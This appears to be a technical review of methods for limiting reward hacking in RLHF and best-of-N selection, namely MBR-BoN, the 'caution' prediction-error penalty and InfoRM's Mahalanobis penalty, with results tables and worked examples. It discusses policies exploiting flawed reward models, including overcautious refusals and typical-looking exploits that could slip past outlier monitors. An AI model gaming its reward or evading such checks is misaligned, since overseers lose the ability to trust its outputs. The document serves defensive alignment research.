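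In most settings, MBR-BoN selected responses with higher gold scores and lower proxy scores than plain best-of-*N*. Some of the responses that the proxies overrated must therefore have been outliers in the encoder's embedding space, and the penalty removed enough of them to outweigh the good responses it also rejected. The advantage shrank when the proxy was better. With SHP-XL as the gold model and SHP-Large as the proxy, whose rank correlation is 0.66, the best penalty weight was close to zero. In a separate test with another gold model, MBR-BoN had no advantage over plain best-of-*N* when the proxy was trained on 4,000 noise-free comparisons from the gold model's training data.

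The researchers chose $\lambda$ by trying values from 0.000001 to 20 on 1,000 development prompts and keeping the one with the highest gold score. For the two SHP models the chosen weights ranged from 0.05 to 2. For OASST the choice was 20 on all three datasets, which was the largest value they tried, so an even larger weight might have worked better. (Some of this variation may simply reflect the different scales of the reward models' scores.)

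Tuning the penalty weight on the gold score limits what the experiment can show about exploitation. If the penalty had steered selection towards typical-looking exploits, the gold score would have fallen and tuning would have picked a weight near zero, which gives plain best-of-*N*. The harmful case in the two-variable example would therefore have shown up as a lack of improvement. A developer running RLHF has no gold model, although a small set of human ratings might serve instead. Jinnai and colleagues found that tuning on as few as ten development prompts was enough to beat plain best-of-*N*. In RLHF, however, each candidate weight needs its own training run, and a weight that suits the starting policy may not suit the policy later in training.

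Reducing *N* also limits reward hacking, and it needs no encoder. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that plain best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* achieves an optimal win rate, provided that the reward model rarely misorders pairs of ordinary samples. Reward hacking returns if *N* is too large. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are exploits that the reward model scores above everything else. These exploits hardly affect the reward model's average accuracy, but the chance of selecting one rises from about 8% at $N = 8$ to 72% at $N = 128$. If the exploits have typical vectors, the similarity term does not distinguish them from other responses.

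### Win rates against plain best-of-N

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared MBR-BoN with plain best-of-*N* prompt by prompt, again using Eurus as the judge and counting ties as half a win. They added two proxies, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B. On AlpacaFarm the win rates were between 49.0% and 50.7%, and on the helpfulness data between 49.9% and 52.5%. Ties pull these figures towards 50%, since the two methods often select the same response. The clearest gains were on the harmlessness data:

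| Proxy reward model | Rank correlation with Eurus | MBR-BoN | Similarity alone | Length term | Random sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 62.2% | 57.4% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 57.1% | 50.7% | 54.2% | 46.3% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 50.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 28.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 52.1% | 40.8% | 52.2% | 26.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 49.9% | 14.8% | 51.6% | 7.1% |

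Much of the gain behind the 62.2% in the top row came from relying less on SHP-Large, a nearly useless reward model. A random sample also beat the response that SHP-Large ranked highest, and choosing by similarity alone, with no reward model, won 57.4% of the time. With RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate of the five reward models, MBR-BoN gained nothing on any of the three datasets.

Some of the improvement may come simply from discouraging very short answers. The length term does this by replacing the encoder with a penalty of $\lambda/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Across the three datasets and five proxies, it had a higher win rate than MBR-BoN in nine of the fifteen comparisons and tied in one. The encoder did much better in the two cases with the weakest reward models. In the other cases, there is little evidence that comparing meanings achieves more than favoring longer answers.

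### A guarantee that excludes encoder-blind errors

MBR-BoN does protect the true reward if the reward model's errors change slowly enough across the encoder's space. Write $\varepsilon(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ for the amount by which the reward model overrates $y$, and suppose that every pair of samples satisfies

$$|\varepsilon(y) - \varepsilon(y')| \le \lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(e(y), e(y')\big)\Big)$$

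Averaging over $y'$ then gives

$$r^*(y) - \bar r^* \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - \bar{\hat r} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y}\Big(1 - \cos\big(e(y), e(y')\big)\Big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the samples. Apart from terms that are the same for every candidate, the right-hand side is the MBR-BoN score. The method therefore selects the response with the largest guaranteed improvement over an average sample. If that response has a proxy reward 0.4 above average and an average cosine distance of 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its true reward is at least 0.25 above average.

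The condition is strictest for responses with similar vectors, where an exploit would be hardest to detect. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.99 may differ in error by at most 0.005. If their vectors are identical, their errors must be identical too, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The guarantee thus excludes by assumption the possibility in question, that the reward model makes additional errors when a response changes in ways the encoder can't detect.

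Ichihara and colleagues prove a related result for a stochastic version of the method, which chooses the probability distribution over the samples that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the Wasserstein distance from the reference distribution. Their theorem shows that this is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over all errors that obey the same condition. The equivalence requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between neighboring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1, which is more than the two smaller distances combined (0.59). The Wasserstein penalty can therefore exceed the worst-case loss, which makes the method more cautious than the theorem requires, but the lower bound still holds.

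They did not test whether the errors of real reward models meet the condition. In their experiments, the stochastic version had win rates between 49.5% and 51.2%, and tuning gave it a weight of 0.001 or less in about half the settings, so it behaved much like plain best-of-*N*. MBR-BoN produced larger gains, but their theorem does not cover it.

### How far best-of-N can search

MBR-BoN has a limited supply of exploits to choose from, because every candidate comes from a model that nobody has optimized against the proxy or the encoder. Researchers commonly give the KL divergence of best-of-*N* sampling as

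$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 3.86 nats for $N = 128$. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this expression is an upper bound and not the exact value. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, best-of-*N* can never move more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every individual response is very improbable, as is usually the case for long texts.

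The same bound applies to MBR-BoN. If a type of response has probability $p$, no rule for picking one of $N$ samples can select that type more often than $1 - (1-p)^N$, the chance that at least one sample is of that type. If the model writes a particular exploit once in 10,000 responses, there is a 1.3% chance that at least one of 128 samples contains it. Reinforcement learning can raise the exploit's probability over many updates, and a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the starting model.

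Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats of KL with best-of-*N* sampling. Their reinforcement learning runs reached far higher KL, which grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. They caution against comparing the two methods by KL alone, because some of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the gold scores were more similar. Reinforcement learning therefore probably exceeds best-of-*N* in search strength by less than the difference in KL implies, but it can keep raising the proxy score with further training, while best-of-128 is limited to 128 candidates.

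However, a small KL budget does not make the penalty safe. With a KL cap of 3.86 instead of 12.5, adding the penalty $u^2$ in the two-variable example still lowers the true reward from 1.24 to −2.28. The example lets the policy shift its responses smoothly, which selection from 128 samples can only approximate. The better gold scores of MBR-BoN are therefore some evidence that the errors of these reward models were less harmful than those in the example, at least among ordinary samples.

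### Training on the selected responses

Jinnai and colleagues also trained models on MBR-BoN's choices. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They drew 128 responses to each of 9,690 AlpacaFarm instructions and to each of 5,000 prompts from each part of hh-rlhf. The preferred response was the one that MBR-BoN selected with OASST as the proxy, and the rejected response was the one with the lowest proxy reward. In three training runs per dataset, the resulting models had higher average Eurus scores than models trained on plain best-of-*N* choices. GPT-4o, judging 300 test prompts per dataset, also favored the MBR-BoN-trained models overall.

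This experiment does change a policy's weights, but the penalty affects only the choice of training examples. Once DPO begins, neither the encoder nor the proxy scores any new responses. If the model starts to write typical-looking text that the proxy would overrate, it gets no further reward for it, so the exploit cannot grow from one update to the next. The similarity term also applies only to the preferred response in each pair, so the model does not learn directly to avoid atypical text. Repeating the cycle of sampling, selection and training several times would be closer to RLHF and could let such an exploit grow.

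### A Wasserstein penalty during reinforcement learning

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) applies a Wasserstein penalty during reinforcement learning itself. At each position, the penalty compares the policy's next-token probabilities with the reference model's, rather than comparing whole responses. It measures how much probability must move between tokens, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two tokens is the distance between their vectors in the reference model's fixed embedding table. Moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" therefore adds less to the penalty than moving the same amount from "cat" to "table", whereas KL divergence doesn't depend on the tokens' meanings.

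An exact calculation would be too slow, so the method uses a smoothed version that assigns a penalty to each token and subtracts it from the reward. Each training step took only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 rated the results better than those of KL-regularized training 61% of the time on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so 53% of the time on summaries. Each of the main comparisons used five random draws of 50 prompts.

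These results suggest that a penalty based on frozen embeddings can work within ordinary RLHF training without destabilizing it. They provide much less evidence about exploits that look typical. GPT-4 compared finished policies, and a better final policy may still have gained some of its reward from the proxy's mistakes. The new penalty also behaved much like the one it replaced (their correlation during training was 0.92), although it was generally more lenient. Because it works one token at a time, it does not measure how unusual the complete response is. A single wrong digit could also incur little penalty if its vector is similar to the correct digit's.

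### The search for a direct test

Two more searches in December 2026 also found no direct test of a frozen sentence-encoder penalty in RLHF. A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), rewards a policy for the cosine similarity between its output and a reference text. The reward is zero below a similarity threshold and rises to 1 above it. The sentence encoder is the main source of reward, so the setup does not test whether a policy can satisfy an encoder while exploiting a separate reward model.

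*From Curiosity to Caution* and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* use penalties closer to a frozen-encoder outlier penalty, but both rely on the reward model's own features rather than a separate encoder.

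## A penalty from the reward model's own frozen features

*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block, describes an outlier penalty based on the reward model's own hidden states. On school mathematics problems, the penalty prevented most of the accuracy loss that occurs with plain best-of-*N* sampling when *N* is large. It seems to have worked at least partly by favoring answers in the expected format, which wrong answers can also have.

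### Turning a prediction error into a penalty

The method, called caution, uses two networks. The target consists of the lower layers of a frozen reward model, which turn a prompt and response into a vector $T(x,y)$. The predictor is a separate network that reads the same text and learns to output the same vector. Yu, Wu and Block trained it on up to 5,000 responses that a language model had written to ordinary problems. They then froze the predictor too and used its squared error on each new response as the outlier score:

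$$s(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Training the predictor requires no human labels or correct answers, so "typical" means similar to what the language model usually writes, including its usual mistakes. The researchers treat the language model's usual responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but a small prediction error does not prove that the reward model learned from similar text.

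Caution reverses random network distillation, a technique that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to make game-playing agents seek out unfamiliar situations. Their target was a network with random weights, and their predictor learned to copy it on situations the agent had already met. They added the prediction error to the agent's reward as a bonus for novelty, whereas caution subtracts it. To check that the error falls with familiarity, they trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error was on new images of that digit.

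### Why the error grows on unfamiliar text

A linear example from the appendix of *From Curiosity to Caution* explains the effect. Let the target multiply a response's vector $y$ by a random matrix $W^*$, and let the predictor start from another random matrix $W_0$. Suppose that all the training responses lie in a subspace $V$. Gradient descent changes the predictor only along directions that occur in its training data, so it learns to match the target on $V$ and keeps its initial weights everywhere else. If $y_\perp$ is the part of a response outside $V$, the error after training is

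$$\lVert (W_0 - W^*)\,y_\perp\rVert^2 \approx 2\,\lVert y_\perp\rVert^2$$

The approximation holds when the networks have many outputs, $m$, and the entries of both matrices have variance $1/m$.

For example, suppose the training responses vary only along the first of two axes, and none goes beyond 5. A new response at (3, 2) then has an error of about 8, and one at (3, 0) has an error of zero. A response at (30, 0) also has an error of zero, although the Mahalanobis distance would flag it as an outlier. A nonlinear predictor might make large errors that far from its training data, but we can't infer this from the linear argument.

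There is a more general reason to treat the error as a measure of uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that in infinitely wide networks the expected squared error is proportional to the variance of a deep ensemble, which measures how much the outputs of networks trained from different random starting points differ. The proof requires a random target with the same architecture as the predictor, but Caution's target is a trained reward model, so the result supports the method only by analogy.

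Prediction error can also be high for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues note that a predictor may be too simple to copy its target, and they avoid this by choosing a target that the predictor could in principle reproduce exactly. The predictors that worked best for caution had a simpler architecture than the target, so some of their error may reflect the complexity of a response's features. This would penalize some familiar but complicated answers.

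### Results with 512 samples

Yu, Wu and Block sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small public language model, and judged each selected response by whether its answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

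They rescaled the reward and the outlier score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In their experiments, a weight $\lambda$ of 0 means the reward alone and a weight of 1 means the penalty alone, which implies a combined score of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

At a weight of 0.8, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. Each cell in the table shows the highest accuracy at any *N*, then the accuracy at *N* = 512.

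| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination did best. It lost only 1.5 points from its peak, compared with nearly 8 for the reward model alone. Removing the reward model lowered the final accuracy slightly, from 81.1% to 80.3%, so it still contributed to the result.

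On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, which was steering selection towards wrong answers at *N* = 512. When the two were combined, the penalty helped by reducing the reward model's influence. The similarity term in MBR-BoN also gave its largest gains with the weakest reward models. The researchers attribute the failure to problems much harder than those in the reward model's training data. They identify the model only as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model. The listed training data for one public model that fits this description, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), covers summaries, web-based answers, synthetic instructions and chatbot dialogue, but includes no dedicated mathematics dataset.

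In these results, the outlier score also served as a second proxy for correctness. Choosing the most typical of 512 responses optimizes that score, and it worked because typical responses were more often correct than the ones the reward model preferred. A policy trained on the same score could learn to produce typical responses that are no more likely to be correct.

### Accuracy below the level of guessing

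The figure of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is too low to come from poor judgement alone. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, eight of the benchmark's 23 tasks have two possible answers and another five have at most five. If all tasks count equally, random guessing on those 13 tasks would give an overall accuracy of at least

$$\tfrac{8}{23}\times 50\% + \tfrac{5}{23}\times 20\% \approx 21.7\%$$

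The penalty alone, at 22.1%, only just exceeds this level.

A reward model that can't recognize correct answers should still pick them fairly often when there are only two options. The most likely explanation for a lower rate is that many of its preferred responses gave no final answer that the grading program could read. Some may have omitted the required answer line, and others may have reached the 1,024-token limit before their conclusion. If so, much of the penalty's benefit on BigBench-Hard came from restoring readable answers, and the 20-point gain is weak evidence that the penalty can detect bad reasoning.

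Yu, Wu and Block describe a similar effect on GSM8K. They write that most responses to the easier problems contain the correct answer but some do not follow the specified format, and that the penalty at least filters those out. This would raise measured accuracy even if the penalty did not help separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

### Reward-model features compared with random features

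The choice of target made a large difference. The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with a randomly initialized target, as in ordinary random network distillation. At a weight of 0.8, final accuracy was 81.0% with reward-model features and 74.9% with random features, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone in this test. Random features reduced the decline at large *N*, but they did not raise peak accuracy at any weight above the 78.9% the reward model reached alone.

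This fits the argument for shared features. A random network may respond strongly to differences in text that don't affect the reward, while a reward model's features reflect what it learned from human preferences. In a smaller test with 100 problems, taking features from deeper in the reward model also raised final accuracy, from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten. Deeper features are closer to the reward head's input, but the predictor also had more layers in these runs.

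A pretrained sentence encoder would fall between the two targets. Its features carry meaning, unlike those of a random network, but it has not learned to predict this reward. The comparison did not include one, so it is unclear whether a sentence encoder would perform more like the reward model or the random network.

More accurate predictors were worse at detecting outliers, judging by the accuracy of the selected answers. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had a reconstruction error of 0.127 and final accuracies of 80.2% and 78.4%. Four simplified predictors had errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and final accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. The researchers conclude that the more accurate predictors had learned to reproduce the target on unfamiliar responses too, which removed the signal that the penalty depends on. Burda and colleagues had considered this possibility and argued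 from their image experiment that ordinary training does not generalize that far.

Among the simplified predictors, lower reconstruction error did not go with lower accuracy, so the evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from the difference between the two architectures. Still, a developer can't choose a predictor by its training error alone. Comparing predictors requires some measure of true quality, which the developer also needs to set the penalty weight.

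### A wrong answer in the expected format

The prompt in the GSM8K tests asked the language model to end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. Yu, Wu and Block illustrate the penalty with a problem about laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds, but one response gave 50 after a detailed and plausible calculation, and left out the answer line. The reward model ranked this response first among 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. In a second example, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer about a pet shop from 976th to first.

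The paper prints six full responses, three correct and three wrong, including four in its appendix. Only the correct ones have the answer line, so these examples can't show whether the penalty responds to the mistake or to the missing line.

A wrong answer that does have the line will probably get a low penalty. The predictor was trained to reproduce the reward model's features on unfiltered responses, some of which must have been wrong but properly formatted. The arithmetic mistake in the laundry problem might also change those features very little.

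Suppose that a correct and a wrong response both follow the format and have an outlier score of −1, one standard deviation below average. The correct one has an average reward of 0, and the wrong one has a reward of 1 because it is more detailed. A third response is also wrong, lacks the answer line, and has a reward of 2 and an outlier score of 1. At a weight of 0.8, their combined scores are:

- correct, expected format: $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 = 0.8$
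- wrong, expected format: $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 = 1.0$
- wrong, no answer line: $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 = -0.4$

The penalty removes the badly formatted exploit, but the wrong answer in the expected format scores highest. Increasing the penalty's weight would narrow that answer's lead over the correct one but never reverse it.

The overview diagram in *From Curiosity to Caution* does include such a case. It ranks a wrong answer of 365 with a marked final line below the correct answer of 624 once the penalty applies, but it gives no measured scores. In the GSM8K test, 18.9% of the responses that caution selected from 512 candidates were still wrong, and the paper does not report how many of those wrong responses followed the format.

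Training on format alone can produce large gains in measured accuracy that soon stop. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a reward for putting math answers in the right format, whether or not they were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three test sets rose from 36.6% to 51.6%, close to the 53.0% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 or so steps, after which accuracy barely changed. The format reward recovered less of the gain with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising accuracy from 18.7% to 30.4%, compared with 38.7% for the correctness reward.

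An outlier penalty that works mainly through format could stop helping just as quickly. Once a policy almost always writes the answer line, format no longer separates good responses from bad ones, and the reward model has more influence on which responses training reinforces. Xin and colleagues' format-only runs had no flawed reward model, so accuracy levelled off. With a reward model that prefers long, wrong solutions, accuracy might fall instead.

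### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem that supports caution excludes typical-looking exploits by assuming that the reward model errs only in directions that do not affect the true reward. In the notation of the linear example, those directions lie outside a low-dimensional subspace $V$. The theorem also assumes that both rewards are linear, that responses follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, and that the predictor's training data lie within $V$, where the predictor matches the target exactly. Its penalty is the prediction error, while the experiments use the squared error.

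Under these assumptions, plain best-of-*N* obtains a fixed share of the highest true reward available among the samples:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the spurious part of the reward divided by that of the true reward. If the two standard deviations are equal, the share is about 71% at every *N*. With caution, the shortfall stays below a fixed bound while the best available reward grows, so the share approaches 100%. But the true reward under plain best-of-*N* also keeps growing in this model, so the theorem proves that caution gains more but does not reproduce the fall in accuracy seen in the experiments.

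The assumption about training data doesn't match the experiments either. On GSM8K, the predictor learned from responses from the same language model that later produced the candidates. In the theorem's setting, samples from that distribution would extend outside $V$. A linear predictor trained on enough of them would match the target everywhere, so the penalty would disappear. Caution's success in practice must depend on the predictor's limited capacity or training, which the theorem leaves out.

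### Policies trained against a prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block used their penalty to select among responses from a fixed language model, as with MBR-BoN, and did not train a policy against it. Selecting one of 512 responses shifts the model's output distribution by at most about 5.2 nats of KL divergence. The experiments therefore do not test the penalty on responses that training has adapted to the predictor's weaknesses.

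Researchers have trained policies against similar penalties in simulated robot control, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) turned exploration bonuses into penalties for unfamiliar actions, but random network distillation performed poorly in its experiments. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found that the prediction error did detect unfamiliar actions, but the policy could not learn to reduce it. They solved this by changing how the target network combines the robot's state with its action. The policy then learned to imitate the recorded actions when trained on the penalty alone, and in full training it performed about as well as methods that use ensembles. They also kept the predictor no larger than the target, because larger predictors sometimes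 copied the target too well on unfamiliar actions, as happened with caution.

Their policy learned from gradients that passed through the penalty. RLHF usually treats the penalty as a number attached to a finished response, so the original difficulty may not arise with language models. The recorded rewards were also the task's real rewards, and the penalty had to control errors in estimating the value of unfamiliar actions. The experiments show that a policy can reduce a frozen prediction error to about the level of ordinary data, but they included no reward model that was wrong about familiar actions.

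## A Mahalanobis penalty inside reinforcement learning

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Yuchun Miao and five co-authors, applies the outlier penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy can adapt to it over many updates. The researchers tested four language models, and GPT-4 rated the penalized policies better in every case, with the largest gains on prompts about harmful topics. But the penalty uses the reward model's own features, and the researchers looked for only three familiar kinds of reward hacking.

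### A reward model with compressed features

The reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a training term that penalizes features for carrying information about the text. InfoRM reduces each prompt and response to 128 or 256 features. For each feature $j$, it outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $\tau_j$, and during training it draws the feature's value at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. A small neural network then turns the values into a reward.

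For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training maximizes

$$\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \eta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j^2 + \tau_j^2 - 1 - \log \tau_j^2\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second is the KL divergence between each feature's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response has zero KL divergence, but its value is pure noise. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL divergence of 2.32. At $\eta = 0.1$, the setting that worked best, this subtracts 0.23 from the objective for each response, so training tends to keep such a feature only if it improves the prediction of human choices by more than that.

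The bottleneck is meant to remove details that people don't care about, such as length. But the objective gives no reason to discard a misleading clue that helps predict human choices, as length does when raters often pick the longer answer. Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM nevertheless wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to have reduced the bias toward length.

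InfoRM also generalized somewhat better. With Llama2-7B, it scored 68.7% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 64.9% for the standard version. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, both versions scored about 73%. InfoRM's preference therefore still did not match the human choice in more than a quarter of these comparisons, although some of those choices may be unreliable.

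### Subtracting the distance

The penalty is called information bottleneck latent regularization, or IBL. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers run the starting model's responses through InfoRM and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features. InfoRM then stays fixed. For each response the policy writes, InfoRM supplies a reward and a feature vector $z$. The policy learns through PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and the objective is

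$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \gamma \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}\,\right]$$

In this objective, IBL replaces the usual KL penalty. The starting model's answers serve as the reference set, much as the samples do in MBR-BoN. The error bound for shared features motivates the penalty, but that bound assumes a linear reward head, and InfoRM's head is a neural network.

IBL subtracts the distance rather than its square, so it may not stop the policy from drifting when the reward rises steadily. Suppose that training shifts the policy's responses by $t$ standard deviations along one of 128 features and leaves their spread unchanged. Their typical distance from the mean is then about $\sqrt{128 + t^2}$, which grows by less than 1 for each additional standard deviation. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a reward that rises by 0.05 per standard deviation, the penalty grows faster than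 the reward once the shift passes about 6.5 standard deviations. If the reward rises by 0.1 or more, the penalty never grows faster. A squared penalty would eventually outgrow any linear reward. In the experiments, the reward may have leveled off by itself, or training may have ended before the policy moved that far.

### Results on four language models

The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on chatbot conversations that users had shared online. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then ran PPO on roughly equal numbers of prompts from the two datasets. GPT-4 compared the finished policies' responses, judging each pair twice, once in each order.

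With Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with IBL won 39.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone, tied 44.5% and lost 16.3%, a margin (wins minus losses) of 22.9 percentage points. The table gives the margin for all four models.

| Model | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against KL | Harmlessness, against KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
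| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |

IBL helped more when there was more reward hacking to prevent. Policies trained with InfoRM alone got somewhat worse late in training on harmlessness prompts, but not on helpfulness prompts. Adding IBL made the late stages more stable. In a separate test with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which leaves fewer opportunities for hacking, IBL's margin on harmlessness prompts was only 8.7 points.

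The comparison with KL shows the opposite pattern. IBL and the KL penalty performed almost equally well on harmlessness prompts, but policies with a KL penalty did much worse on helpfulness prompts. IBL barely improved on InfoRM alone on the helpfulness prompts, so the KL penalty was probably worse than no penalty there. The researchers' explanation is that a KL penalty discourages unfamiliar wording even when the content is good, whereas IBL permits any wording with typical features. IBL would therefore also permit an exploit with typical features.

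Some of the difference may also come from the strength of the KL penalty, which the researchers chose by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *InfoRM* that this choice matters. InfoRM won 49% of helpfulness comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty when the KL weight was 0.001, and 62% when it was 0.1.

The bottleneck does not remove the need for a penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

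### The choice of distance and features

The researchers compared three outlier scores on the same InfoRM features, using Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm prompts. Mahalanobis distance separated the responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked from both normal responses and those of the starting model. The groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance. Cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response, hacked or not, so a penalty based on it would have had almost no effect.

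The cosine result suggests that the feature vectors share a large common component, so they all point in nearly the same direction. Mahalanobis distance removes that component by subtracting the mean. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it gives a reason not to choose cosine distance just because it is the usual measure for sentence encoders.

Euclidean distance can still be useful in this space when applied differently. Miao and colleagues grouped a policy's responses into clusters, then measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting model. The sum of these distances, weighted by cluster size, jumped between steps 600 and 700 of one training run, just as outliers appeared.

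The feature space mattered too. In a standard reward model's features, outliers did not reliably mark hacked responses, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* concludes that IBL is suitable only for InfoRM. That conclusion rests on a visual comparison of two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. It also seems too strong, because the caution method improved best-of-*N* selection using an ordinary reward model's features.

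The result is discouraging for a general sentence encoder. It is not trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences, so many of its outliers may have nothing to do with hacking. InfoRM also reads the prompt together with the response, which is important for detecting excess caution. The same refusal may be right for a request to build a bomb and wrong for a question about Christmas traditions, but an encoder that read only the response would give it the same score in both cases.

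### What GPT-4 looked for

GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused in a needlessly cautious way, or drifted extensively from the topic. Across 15 datasets and all four models, these responses lay much farther from the reference mean than the policy's other responses. One of them, an answer about the best soil for a cactus, covers drainage and acidity, wishes the user luck, and then gives instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

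The labeling instructions did not mention factual errors, flattery or false confidence, so GPT-4 would probably label a short, fluent and wrong answer as normal. If that answer also had typical features, it would count as evidence that normal responses stay close to the reference set. The experiments therefore show that three visible faults tend to produce outliers, but they don't test whether other exploits do.

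The paper's sample responses include an error that these criteria would miss. Asked how people discovered that the Earth is round, a policy trained with the researchers' method repeated the myth that the medieval Church believed the Earth was flat. The accompanying comment calls this answer the most comprehensive and informative of the four. The starting model's answer contains similar historical errors, so reinforcement learning probably did not introduce them.

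### An outlier rate measured in the penalized space

The researchers also use Mahalanobis distance to monitor training. If the reference features are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of a policy's responses that lie beyond a cut-off that only 1% of reference responses should exceed. With 128 features, the cut-off is a distance of about 13, compared with about 11.3 for an ordinary response. (The researchers also transform the features to make hacked responses stand out, so their actual cut-offs may differ.)

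MOP worked well as a warning for policies trained on a standard reward model. It stayed low at first, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Using MOP to decide when to stop training produced a Llama2-7B policy that did better in GPT-4's comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty. In those runs, InfoRM's features were not part of the training objective, so training did not directly push the policy to keep MOP low.

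With IBL, the policy does have that incentive, because the objective penalizes the same distance that MOP uses. A low MOP then shows that the policy has satisfied the penalty, but it doesn't rule out a remaining exploit, since a successful second-order Goodhart effect would also produce typical distances.

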